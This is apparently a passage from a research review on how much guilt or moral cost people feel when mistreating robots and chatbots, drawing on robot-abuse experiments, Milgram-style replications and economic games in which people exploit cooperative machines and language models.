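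The psychologist Albert Bandura counted dehumanisation among the methods of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people keep their conscience from restraining them. They can also give cruelty a milder name, blame the victim, play down the damage or say that someone else was responsible. A person who torments a chatbot can say that he is only testing it, that it gave him a stupid answer, or that it will have forgotten everything by tomorrow. Some viewers of the spider robot made excuses for a stranger. One told Yang and colleagues that breaking the legs was probably a test of how the robot would react.

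That viewer had done nothing to feel guilty about, so the remark may have been an honest guess. The same problem arises whenever the idea is applied to machines. Someone who says that a prisoner can't suffer is wrong and probably has a motive for saying it, but someone who says the same of a six-legged robot is very likely right. A low rating of a robot's mind is therefore not evidence that the person feels guilty. A rating that fell after the person harmed the robot would be better evidence, but getting it requires asking both before and after.

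Seeing a robot treated kindly may make people dehumanise it less. Küster and Swiderska showed people pictures in which a hand offered some faces a flower and pointed a taser at others. People dehumanised the robotic face less when it was offered the flower, at about 4 compared with 5 on a seven-point scale. But the scale included items about treating the figure as an object, so some people may have been describing what the hand was doing.

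Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. People who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than people who imagined moving it to the next room, and they were more reluctant to throw it away. Imagining that the relative repaired it had no such effect. Imagining a repair did not make people significantly more reluctant to hit the robot with a bat. Most participants were about 20 and knew the researchers or their assistants, and nobody touched a real robot. The results suggest that looking after a machine makes people want to keep it, but give little reason to expect that people will be less violent toward it.

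People who scored higher on psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness, saw less capacity for pleasure in the robot, regardless of what they had imagined doing. If M depends on perceived feeling, it will be lowest in some of the people others most want to restrain.

### Why more humanlike machines don't get steadily more concern

If guilt depends on perceived mind, designers might hope to protect robots by making them look more human. The experiment with the three abused robots tested this idea. It appears in two papers, the 2026 one already described and *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Both report 201 participants with a mean age of 43.60, of whom 107 were men and 93 women, and identical statistics for anger and for how human the robots seemed. They almost certainly describe the same people, so they should count as a single experiment, even though the 2026 paper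 cites the 2025 one among earlier research that agrees with it.

Viewers reported more anger at the abuse of the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than of the spider (3.04). Anger therefore rose between the spider and the two-legged robot, then levelled off as the shape became more human. Guilt differed less, averaging 3.46 for the two-legged robot, 3.15 for the humanoid and 2.70 for the spider. The 2025 paper describes both higher figures as significantly above the spider's, but its table supports this only for the two-legged robot. The guilt people reported after watching a video may also differ from what someone feels after kicking a robot.

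The simple explanation for the levelling off is that viewers did not find the humanoid reliably more human than the two-legged robot, so the experiment had only two clear levels of humanlikeness. The abuse also varied, and only the videos of the two-legged robot and the humanoid showed people kicking and laughing. That looks like bullying whatever the target is, so the extra anger may have had as much to do with the people as with the robots' shape. Filming the same kick with each robot would have avoided this.

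Another explanation is the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and seem eerie and repellent. If eeriness destroyed sympathy, viewers should have felt the least sympathy for the eeriest robot. They rated the two-legged robot the eeriest, although its lead over the humanoid was within the margin of error, and they were at least as angry on its behalf as they were for the others. Software that analysed their faces through webcams also detected more flashes of anger for the two-legged robot than for either of the others. People may want to avoid an eerie robot and still care if it is abused.

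A human shape may also be the wrong cue, since two legs suggest that a machine can walk but don't show whether it can feel. Ouellette found that human design features made no difference to people's willingness to harm a delivery robot, which makes sense if shape matters only when it suggests feeling. But adding signs of feeling can cause other problems. Grundke and colleagues review experiments in which people found robots described as having feelings eerier than simple tools, though they found no such dislike in their own first experiment. Küster and Swiderska cite evidence that robots that look too human can threaten people's sense of being special, and that feeling threatened makes dehumanisation worse.

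### What people believe about chatbots

All of these experiments used robots in stories, drawings or videos. A chatbot has no body to injure, but it can talk about its supposed feelings far better than George could. In a survey of 300 US residents published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that a majority would attribute at least some possibility of subjective experience to large language models, and that the answers varied with how often people used them. Accepting that possibility is far from being convinced, and chatbots have improved a great deal since the survey.

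It is much less clear whether such beliefs affect how people treat chatbots. Zeng and colleagues analysed logs of what users typed in 2023, but the logs don't show whether those users thought the models could feel. The nearest evidence comes from older, simpler machines. In Keijsers and Bartneck's study, participants who saw less mind in a virtual robot were mostly more aggressive toward it, as the theory predicts. If the same holds for language models, users who think a chatbot might feel something should insult it less.

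But the relation can reverse, as it did for some participants in the Nao experiment who had seen the video about robots replacing workers. Someone who fears losing their job might resent a chatbot more if they believe it has a mind.

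## What people will give up to avoid hurting a robot

People may say that it is wrong to torment a robot and still not mind doing it much. Watching what they do when they have a robot in front of them and a reason to hurt it helps to estimate M, the moral cost. Researchers have measured bodily arousal, hesitation, refusal and, in a few experiments, what people give up to spare the robot. Arousal is the weakest evidence because it involves no sacrifice, and many people also show it during horror films they chose to watch. Sacrifice is the strongest evidence because someone who gives up time or money to spare a robot must mind hurting it at least that much, unless they have some other reason to leave it alone.

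### Bodily arousal

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed 40 people films of a toy dinosaur robot. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the toy purred and babbled when someone showed it affection, and cried and made choking noises when someone abused it. Viewers became physically agitated during the abuse and reported negative feelings afterwards.

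In a second experiment, 14 people watched films of a robot and a human while lying in a brain scanner. Their brains responded similarly to affection toward either, but more strongly to abuse of the human. The sample was small, and similar brain activity doesn't prove similar feelings, because the same brain regions are active in many different states.

The agitation may partly be a reaction to the sound, since choking noises are unpleasant whatever makes them. The viewers were also watching someone else do the harm, whereas M is what people feel about harm they do themselves. In *Facing Social Robots*, Menne (2019) describes both conscious and unconscious emotional reactions to robots, and asks whether people can avoid having them. If they can't, the reactions may come too easily to predict what anyone will do.

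### Hesitation

People often put off what they are reluctant to do, so several researchers have measured the delay. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues had people play a game with a cat-faced robot and then told them to switch it off. People hesitated three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither.

In 2015, Kate Darling and her colleagues gave people a mallet and told them to hit a small, bug-shaped robot. Some had first read a short story saying that the robot was named Frank and that its favourite colour was red. According to a summary by Wieringa and colleagues, people hesitated more if they had read such a story. People who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel sympathy for others in trouble, also hesitated longer, especially if the robot had a story. This suggests that sympathy explains some of the delay.

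But people told to hit someone else's robot with a mallet may hesitate for reasons other than concern for the robot. They may wonder whether the instruction is serious, who will pay for the robot, or what the experimenter hopes to see. An experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) shows how misleading hesitation can be. They had 85 people talk to a Nao robot that behaved either sociably or like a machine, then let them choose whether to switch it off. The robot begged about half of them to leave it on.

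People hesitated longest when their robot had behaved like a machine and then begged, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, those people probably hesitated more out of confusion than guilt.

### Refusal

Refusing is stronger evidence than hesitating, because the robot is spared. Of the 43 people who heard the Nao beg, 13 left it on. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its wishes, while others were afraid of doing something wrong. But the experimenter had left the decision to them, so they gave up almost nothing by leaving it on, and even a very small M would have been enough to keep them from switching it off.

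Refusal is harder when someone in authority insists on the harm. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, but the participants didn't know that. Bartneck and his colleagues later repeated the procedure with a robot built from Lego, an experiment he and Jun Hu describe in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (2008). The robot made faces and shook its arms harder as the voltage rose. Following Milgram's script, it complained in a synthetic voice that the shocks hurt.

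Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) used a virtual woman instead. Some participants saw and heard her, and she protested more and more as the shocks grew stronger. Others communicated with her only through text. All of them knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. These are the shares who went on to the last shock:

| Victim | Participants | Went to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Man in the next room (Milgram) | 40 | 26 (65%) |
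| Man in the same room (Milgram) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Lego robot (Bartneck and colleagues) | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Virtual woman, seen and heard (Slater and colleagues) | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Virtual woman, text only (Slater and colleagues) | 11 | 11 (100%) |

Writers usually compare Bartneck's robot experiment with the version of Milgram's in which 65 percent of participants gave the maximum shock. But Bartneck's participants sat at a table facing the robot, so the version with the man in the same room is a fairer comparison. With that version, the gap between human and robot is 60 percentage points instead of 35. The experiments were decades apart and differed in many other ways, so neither gap is exact, but both are large enough to support the conclusion in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

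The 20 people worried about the robot and sympathised with it while they shocked it. Refusing would have meant defying the experimenter, which most people find unpleasant, so B in the model includes avoiding that unpleasantness. Their full obedience shows that M was smaller than B for all 20, but not that it was zero. Milgram's participants often suffered badly and still obeyed, so B can exceed even a large M.

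The virtual woman got more refusals than the robot, even though people knew she didn't exist. Six of the 23 who saw and heard her stopped early, despite some pressure from the experiment to continue. Something about her face and voice made them stop, since they can't have been afraid of breaking her.

Bartneck and Hu then asked people to kill a small crawling robot with a hammer, varying how intelligent the robot seemed. People were willing to destroy it, though some felt uncomfortable and called it poor or innocent. The robot's intelligence affected how destructively people behaved, but Bartneck and Hu warned that practical and methodological problems had compromised the data. Even with sound data, the force of an attack would be a doubtful measure of M, because a reluctant person might land a few timid blows or several hard ones to get it over with.

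### Paying to spare the robot

The easiest way to find out what people would give up to spare a robot is to ask them. Sari Nijssen and her colleagues gave people a hypothetical dilemma in which they could put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. According to *Robot saved, people take the hit*, published by LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works, the individual was a human, an obvious machine, or a humanoid robot described as more human in some stories than in others. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that some people would sacrifice human lives to save a robot, for instance if they believed that it could feel pain. But the participants gave up nothing themselves, so their answers are poor evidence of what someone would give up, even an afternoon, to spare a real robot.

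*Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024) measured how much effort people would put into helping a robot. A robot with a sad, funny or neutral story asked for help up to 24 times, and the researchers recorded when each person first refused. People who got the sad story helped for longer before refusing. But some people started helping again after they refused, and when the researchers accounted for this, the sad story no longer made a significant difference. The study also measured refusals to help, which are milder than hurting a robot.

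Marieke Wieringa, who led the experiments on the stabbed robot George, came closer to measuring M in her doctoral research. In several tests, she and her colleagues asked people to shake a robot violently. Sometimes the robot did nothing. At other times it made pitiful crying sounds through small speakers or, according to Popular Science, enlarged its eyes to look sad. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that people had no difficulty shaking the robot again if it showed no emotion, but were less willing to if it had seemed to suffer. Having hurt the robot may itself have made people more willing to believe it was in pain.

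Wieringa then gave people a choice between shaking the robot and doing a boring task. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people were happy to shake a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task.

This experiment is better evidence of moral cost than the others because people had permission to hurt the robot and a selfish reason to do it, but mostly chose not to, even though sparing it meant sitting through the boredom. Officially, the experimenter favored neither choice.

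Radboud University says only "most people", and gives neither the number of participants nor the length of the task, so it is unclear how much boredom they accepted to avoid shaking the robot. The university says that shaking the robot shortened the boring task, but heise's *Study*, an account on a German technology site, describes it as delaying the task. The university is more likely to be right, since the research was done there. The difference matters because someone who turns down a delay gives up very little.

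The logic of the choice is simple. Suppose that sparing the robot costs someone t extra minutes of the task, and that avoiding a minute of it is worth w to them. By shaking the robot they would gain

B = wt

With no penalty and nobody's opinion to worry about, they spare the robot only if M is at least as large as B, so

M ≥ wt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person accepts ten extra minutes of a task to avoid shaking the robot, and would pay 20 cents to avoid each of those minutes. Their moral cost of shaking it is then at least €2. It could be higher, because they might also have accepted an extra hour. If they shake the robot instead, their moral cost must be below €2.

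The $100 in Ouellette's research on delivery robots is a ceiling of the same kind, though a distant one.

Wieringa's participants could also decide how long to shake the robot, which gives a finer measure of their reluctance. Suppose each second of shaking removes half a minute of the task, worth 10 cents at the same rate. Someone who stops after eight seconds, with part of the task still to do, would apparently give up less than 10 cents to avoid each of those seconds but at least 10 cents to avoid the ninth. Someone who never touches the robot would give up at least 10 cents to avoid even the first second.

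Varying the length of the task would give an estimate rather than a lower bound, because at some length most people would give in and shake the robot. In a similar 2014 experiment with human victims, Molly Crockett and her colleagues offered people varying amounts of money for varying numbers of painful shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. Most people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to be shocked themselves. Offering the same choices with a crying robot in place of the stranger would show how much people demand for hurting a robot, as a fraction of what they demand for hurting a person.

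### Other reasons to leave the robot alone

People may also have chosen the boring task for reasons that have nothing to do with guilt. If K stands for everything else that puts someone off shaking the robot, such as the effort, the noise and the fear of breaking it, then sparing the robot shows only that

M + K ≥ wt

The lower bound on M therefore falls to wt − K. If the task is worth €2 and the person would pay €1.50 to avoid the noise and the risk of breakage, M may be as low as 50 cents.

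The silent robot is the most important control. It was presumably just as heavy and expensive as the crying one, so tired arms and ordinary worry about other people's property can't explain why people treated the two differently. But the comparison shows only that the crying made people more reluctant to shake the robot, not how much more reluctant. If people were already close to refusing with the silent robot, a small pang could have been enough to stop them.

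The crying may also have raised K because it is an unpleasant noise that people could stop by leaving the robot alone. Wieringa's finding that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that shows distress counts against this explanation, though people may report guilt because it seems the decent thing to say.

A better control would be a robot that buzzes just as unpleasantly without sounding hurt. The experimenter could also sell people a mute button. Anyone who bought it and then shook the robot as hard as before would have been bothered by the noise rather than worried about the robot. Or the robot could make no sound at all. *It was Tragic*, a 2025 experiment on switching robots off, had 40 students turn off a robot whose motors either all stopped at once or first moved slowly inward, so the two versions differed only in movement. A robot that cowered silently when shaken would similarly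 let researchers separate pity from dislike of the noise.

Fear of damage may explain some of the choices in Wieringa's test, because people may hear a wail as a warning that something is about to break. But it can't explain every refusal in the other experiments. Nobody could damage Slater's virtual woman, and switching off a Nao does it no harm, yet some people refused in both cases.

I worry more about people's wish to please the experimenter in the boring-task test, where it could push them away from harm, than in the obedience experiments, where it pushed them toward it.

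A crying robot makes it easy to guess that the study is about kindness, and people who guess this may choose the boring task to look good. Comparing it with a silent robot doesn't remove the problem, because the silent robot doesn't provide the same clue. In the model, the pressure to look good is a reputational cost, qR, rather than a moral cost. Experimenters could reduce it by leaving the room and letting people believe that nobody will know what they chose.

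### Programs that only write

None of these experiments measured what people would give up to avoid hurting a chatbot. The closest is the text condition in Slater's study, in which all 11 participants continued to the last shock. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that people find it easier to hurt something they can't see or hear. If text made no difference, the six people who stopped early would still all have been in the other, larger group by chance about one time in 13.

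The virtual woman of 2006 also had a fixed script. A current chatbot can plead at length, mention what the user told it ten minutes earlier, and answer objections, so it might get more sympathy through text than she did. Or people might dismiss its pleading because they know it can write anything.

Wieringa's test would be easy to adapt to chatbots. People could shorten a dull typing task by sending a chatbot cruel messages, and the chatbot would either plead with them or reply neutrally. They would hear no crying that they might want to stop and would have no hardware to worry about breaking, which would largely rule out two of the rival explanations. If people did the test online and anonymously, they would also have less reason to impress the experimenter, and the minutes of typing they accepted would be a cleaner measure of M than any result so far from the shaken robot.

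## Why people exploit cooperative machines without guilt

Economists use games for money to study how people treat a partner when nobody will punish them. A player may refuse to cooperate with a machine because she distrusts it and wants to protect herself, or because she expects it to cooperate and sees that she can earn more by taking advantage of it. Only the second is exploitation. The difference matters because evidence that machines are reliable should reduce distrust but not greed.

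In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In the trust game, the first player either takes a small safe payment for both or lets the second player choose between a fair split and a selfish one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time and each earns more by defecting, but they both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Chicken is similar, except that mutual defection is the worst result for both, as when two drivers race toward each other and neither swerves.

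Distrust can't explain why a player gives little in the dictator game, because the partner has no move to make. It also can't explain why the second player in the trust game defects, because that player already knows that the first player cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, researchers can ask players what they expect their partner to do and compare those expectations with the players' own choices. The ultimatum game is harder to interpret, since a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear that the partner will refuse a lower one.

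### A Prisoner's Dilemma with guilt

Suppose that a Prisoner's Dilemma has these payoffs, with the player's own points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Player defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting gains the player 30 points and costs the partner 70. Let g be the player's guilt per point of harm, measured in points of her own. Her moral cost is then M = 70g, and with no penalty or audience to worry about, she cooperates only if

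70g ≥ 30, so g ≥ 30/70 ≈ 0.43

A player with g = 0.5 would feel 35 points' worth of guilt for a gain of 30, so she cooperates. If her g is only 0.4 when the partner is a machine, she would feel 28 points' worth, so she defects. Because a small drop in guilt can change what someone does, a fall in cooperation doesn't prove that guilt has disappeared.

As g approaches zero, the size of the harm stops mattering. A player with no guilt would take one extra point even if the machine lost 7,000. Making the machine more generous wouldn't deter her, since she would have more to take.

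Distrust enters because the player has to choose before she knows what the partner will do. With these payoffs, defecting gains her 30 points either way. Suppose that she feels guilty only about betraying a partner who cooperates, and believes that the partner will do so with probability c. She then cooperates only if

c × g ≥ 0.43

If a person thinks her partner is 60 percent likely to cooperate (c = 0.6), she will cooperate only if g is at least 0.71. A low c represents distrust, and a low g represents greed. If people expect as much cooperation from machines as from humans but cooperate less with them, their g is probably lower with machines.

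### Equal trust, less cooperation

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Algorithm exploitation*. They recruited Americans online to play a single round against either an anonymous human or an AI, with each point worth two cents. They told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do, and programmed it to cooperate as often as human players had. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the payoffs above, and in the trust game the second player had the same choice between 70 points each and 100 for herself alone.

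| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any of the games. The second players in the trust game provide the clearest evidence of greed, because they knew that their partner had cooperated. Three quarters of them gave up 60 cents rather than leave a human with nothing, but only a third did so for the AI.

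The Stag Hunt tests whether people just want to beat the machine. A player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but 50 points less than if she had cooperated. Most people cooperated with the AI, at a rate not significantly different from that with human partners. Those who expected their partner to cooperate defected slightly more often against the AI than against humans, which Karpus and colleagues attribute to less confidence in that prediction.

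The Prisoner's Dilemma counts also help separate distrust from greed. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 42 of 59 (71 percent) cooperated with a human and 28 of 52 (54 percent) with the AI. Subtracting these from the totals shows that among people who expected defection, 7 of 41 (17 percent) cooperated with a human and 8 of 49 (16 percent) with the AI. People were therefore less cooperative with the AI than with humans only when they expected cooperation they could exploit.

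The first player in the trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, so betraying that player could be seen as no great wrong. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game, in which the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake with nothing extra to gain. The participant then either splits $2 equally or keeps it all. Of those who reached this choice, 43 percent shared with a human and 22 percent with the AI. Keeping everything gains the participant a dollar and costs the partner a dollar, so in the model only someone with a g of at least 1 would share. This may be why even human partners fared worse than in the trust game. Participants who kept everything reported significantly less guilt if their partner was an AI.

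The pattern also appears outside these games. *The art of compensation* summarises a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, in which people became more selfish and tried to exploit the computers. One exception is a student thesis, *The Influence of Guilt on Human Online Prosocial Behavior*, which found no evidence among 73 participants that people felt guiltier or acted more generously toward a human than toward a robot. However, a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

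### Envy without guilt

Economists often explain generosity by a dislike of unequal outcomes. People dislike having less than their partner, called envy, and many also dislike having more, called guilt. *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (De Melo and Gratch, 2015) estimated both from choices in the ultimatum and dictator games. People acted as though they envied machines as much as humans but felt less guilt about leaving machines worse off. *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reported the same contrast in two further experiments, which also asked people how they felt.

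That second measure is useful because guilt inferred from choices may not reflect a feeling of guilt. Someone may share money out of habit, or because they think the experimenter expects it, and the calculation will still count this as guilt.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, used people's choices to estimate how much those earning more than their partner would give up to raise the partner's earnings by £1. Of the 1,198 participants, 899 made decisions, each choosing 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves and the other better for their partner. Some had a human partner, while the others had a machine and were told different things about who would get its money.

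| Partner, and who gets its money | Generous choices | Given up per £1 when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 30% | £0.53 |
| Machine, another participant gets it | 24% | about £0.31 |
| Machine, its programmer gets it | 24% | about £0.31 |
| Machine, keeps it | 13% | about zero |
| Machine, nobody gets it | 9% | about zero |
| Machine, no information | 14% | about zero |

The last column measures the same thing as g, so it can be compared with the threshold of 0.43 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player with the average weight for humans would cooperate with a human she expected to cooperate. With the average weight for a machine that has a human behind it, she would defect, and if the machine had no human behind it, she would feel almost no guilt about defecting.

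A third of second players did cooperate with the AI in the trust game, though, and nobody with a g of zero would do that for the machine's sake. Some may have cooperated because they liked the larger total, which was 140 points, compared with 100 for defecting. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people still cared about the total when no human would get the machine's money. They also found that 3 to 5 percent of people gave money to such machines even when this didn't increase the total, and attributed this to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

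Envy was weak and hardly differed between human and machine partners. People who were behind a human partner would, on average, give up about six pence to destroy £1 of the partner's money, and the estimates for machines were also close to zero. The difference between human and machine partners was in how people felt about being ahead.

### Whether anyone loses the money

If nobody receives a machine's earnings, its loss of 70 points harms nobody, and it is unsurprising that people feel no guilt about taking them. People seem to see it this way. Von Schenk and colleagues describe a survey in which 299 people rated the claim that machines need or desire money at 26 out of 100 on average, compared with 83 for humans.

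Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments with machine partners. In 132 of them, participants were not told what would happen to the machine's money, and the money went to a human in only 9. This is a serious problem for the older research, because many of the participants who seemed ruthless may have assumed that there was no victim.

But people who want the money can choose that assumption because it suits them. Among participants who made decisions without being told where the money went, 42 percent said afterwards that nobody got it, compared with 18 percent of people who read the same instructions but had no decision to make. Of those readers, 21 percent thought that the experimenter kept it, compared with 4 percent of the participants who made decisions.

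People may still exploit a machine when another person bears the loss. They shared more with a machine when its money would go to another person, but still less than with a human partner, even though a person lost out in both cases. *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, likewise found that people were more selfish toward agents acting for other humans than toward those humans directly. When Karpus and colleagues told some participants that their AI earned money for an institution, people still exploited it in the trust game. They cooperated more than before in the game of Chicken, but the researchers ran these experiments during the pandemic and saw signs that people had become more cautious and cooperative in general.

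If a checkout charges too little, the shop loses the same amount whether a cashier or a machine made the mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022) tested the idea that customers feel less guilty about keeping quiet when the mistake is a machine's, and found them less willing to report a machine's mistake than a cashier's. The customers only said what they would do, and their answers may also reflect that telling a cashier is easier than working out how to tell a machine.

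### Japan and the United States

The results so far come mostly from Western countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2021, and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. Among second players in the trust game, 56 percent of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and 66 percent with a human. In the United States, 34 percent cooperated with the AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 42 percent of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and 41 percent with a human.

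The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that the exploitation of cooperative machines is absent in Japan. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61 percent cooperated with the AI and 69 percent with a human. That difference was not significant, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. There is better evidence, mostly from the trust game, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

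Japanese participants who had exploited the AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. These averages leave out anyone whom guilt had stopped from defecting, so they are not evidence that guilt restrained the Japanese participants. This omission may also explain why Americans reported so little guilt about exploiting humans, since most of those who would have felt bad had probably cooperated.

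Karpus and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the countries. People in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have feelings, more concerned about their reputation even when dealing with a machine, or more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's earnings. No one has tested these explanations directly yet. The samples also came from different online job platforms, so they differed in more than country of residence.

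### Why a crying robot gets more sympathy

People readily took money from the cooperative AI in these games, which gave no sign of minding what happened to it. It was more like the silent robot in Marieke Wieringa's research, which people shook without much difficulty, than her crying robot, which most people accepted a boring task to spare.

The kind of harm probably matters most. A robot that cries when shaken gives at least a hint that it might be suffering, but few people think a program needs money. One person can therefore have a substantial g for apparent pain and a g near zero for lost earnings.

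Physical presence may have some effect, since players of online games see only a few symbols. It can't be enough alone, because the silent robot was just as present as the crying one. Concern for a human victim can't explain why people responded differently to the two robots either, since both presumably had an owner.

The temptations also differed. Wieringa's participants could escape some boredom, while the players could earn cash, and people may find it easier to justify keeping money in a game whose rules allow it. No experiment seems to have varied all these factors separately. Researchers could start with the trust game and have the AI respond to betrayal in one round with either a distressed voice or a neutral message. If people then shared more with the distressed AI in a final round, when it could no longer retaliate, pity would explain this better than strategy.

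### What makes people more generous

Some evidence suggests that people treat machines better when the machines display emotion. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money against computer agents with faces. People cooperated more when an agent's expressions suggested that it wanted to cooperate. In an ultimatum game, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale varied whether an agent seemed to act on intentions and whether it expressed emotion. People offered more money to agents with either quality, so both apparent agency and apparent experience can help.

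Neither result proves that people felt guiltier. In a repeated game, a player who sees the agent smile may expect it to keep cooperating, which makes cooperation more profitable. An agent that shows emotion may also seem more likely to reject a low offer out of anger. In the model's terms, the displays could have raised c, the expectation of cooperation, or changed B instead of raising g. A dictator game would avoid this problem because the agent can't respond.

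Lee, Lucas and Gratch found that the mind people perceive in a machine affects them differently in simple dictator and ultimatum games than in a negotiation. After negotiating, people granted moral standing only to agents that they thought could feel. An encounter with only a few anonymous choices may be too brief for such a difference to emerge.

Signs of shared culture can also make people more cooperative with machines. In 2019 Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada reported that people in both Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with humans, but that the difference shrank when the machine had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity. The result for Japan is another reason to doubt that people there lack the bias against machines.

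In research reviewed by Karpus and colleagues, cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing a machine, so a company could get more cooperation by passing its machine off as a human. But this is dishonest, and Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can no longer tell whether their partner is human may begin to exploit humans as well. Telling people truthfully who loses when they take a machine's money is safer, and it restored much of the missing generosity in an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues.

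### Playing against language models

The machines in these experiments were simple programs, and people might treat a partner better if it can hold a conversation. In 2025 Fabian Dvorak and colleagues published an online experiment with 3,552 people in which ChatGPT made some players' decisions. When their partners knew this, they became less fair, less cooperative and less trustworthy, even though a human still received the money. They also became less trusting, unlike the Americans who played against the simpler AI, so both distrust and greed may affect how people treat language models. When people were unsure whether they faced a human or ChatGPT, their behaviour did not get worse.

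In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three sets of 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers introduced it as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. The label had significant effects on most of their measures of cooperation, which shows that beliefs about a partner matter even when the partner is the same. However, the sample was small, and a player in a long game may cooperate only to keep the other side cooperating. The payoffs also made exploitation more tempting. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 2 points and lost the partner 3, so in a single round only a player with a g of at least 0.67 would have cooperated.

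Some language models may be unusually easy to exploit because they keep cooperating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with human players. Humans cooperated in 56 percent of decisions when they kept the same partner and 29 percent when partners changed. The Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon did so more than 87 percent of the time. Phi, however, cooperated in only 28 percent of decisions with a fixed partner.

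No people played against the models in that comparison, but the payoffs in the worked example show how much a player could gain. Against a partner that cooperates every time, a player who always defects earns 100 points a round instead of 70, or 1,500 extra points over 50 rounds, while the partner gets nothing and never retaliates. A player who knew this would need a g of at least 0.43 to hold back, and the average g for a machine with no human behind it was close to zero.

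## What observers conclude about someone who abuses a machine

The players who kept all the money in these games were anonymous, so nobody they knew could think less of them for it. But if a man kicks a delivery robot outside his office, a colleague may see him, decide he is a bully and stop asking him to lunch. If he cares about that, the risk could deter him even if he feels nothing for the robot.

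The reputational penalty for kicking a machine depends on whether an observer sees the kick, recognises it as mistreatment, concludes something bad about the kicker's character and treats him worse because of it. If she disapproves but behaves toward him as before, the penalty (R in the model) is only what her good opinion is worth to him.

Observers may not see any mistreatment if the machine is just a computer. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017), 80 people worked in small groups on a shipwreck survival exercise. Each group gave its answers to either a Nao robot or a laptop displaying a similar face. The machine was set up to get two answers wrong, and in half the groups a man secretly working with the researchers insulted it for this. Participants reported mistreatment of the robot but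 not of the laptop.

The robot also hid its face in its arm when it apologised, as if wiping away tears, which the laptop couldn't do. Someone who overhears a colleague swearing at a chatbot may therefore judge the colleague no more harshly than if they had sworn at a printer, at least if the chatbot shows no sign of distress.

### What people infer from a single act

Readers of the George stories thought much worse of Dr Richardson if he stabbed the robot than if he re-oiled it. Wieringa and colleagues had them rate how prosocial (kind and helpful) he was, using 16 statements such as that he tries to help others. The stabbing affected these ratings far more than it affected how capable of feeling pain readers thought George was. Its effect on the prosociality ratings was large, with a partial eta squared (the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside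 the other factors) of 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second. For George's perceived capacity for pain, the values were only 0.01 and 0.02.

Readers thought no worse of a man for stabbing a robot with emotions than for stabbing one without. In the second experiment, they gave him 3.40 out of 5 for oiling the emotional robot and 3.06 for oiling the other one. Judging from the overall averages, they gave him about 2.5 for stabbing either.

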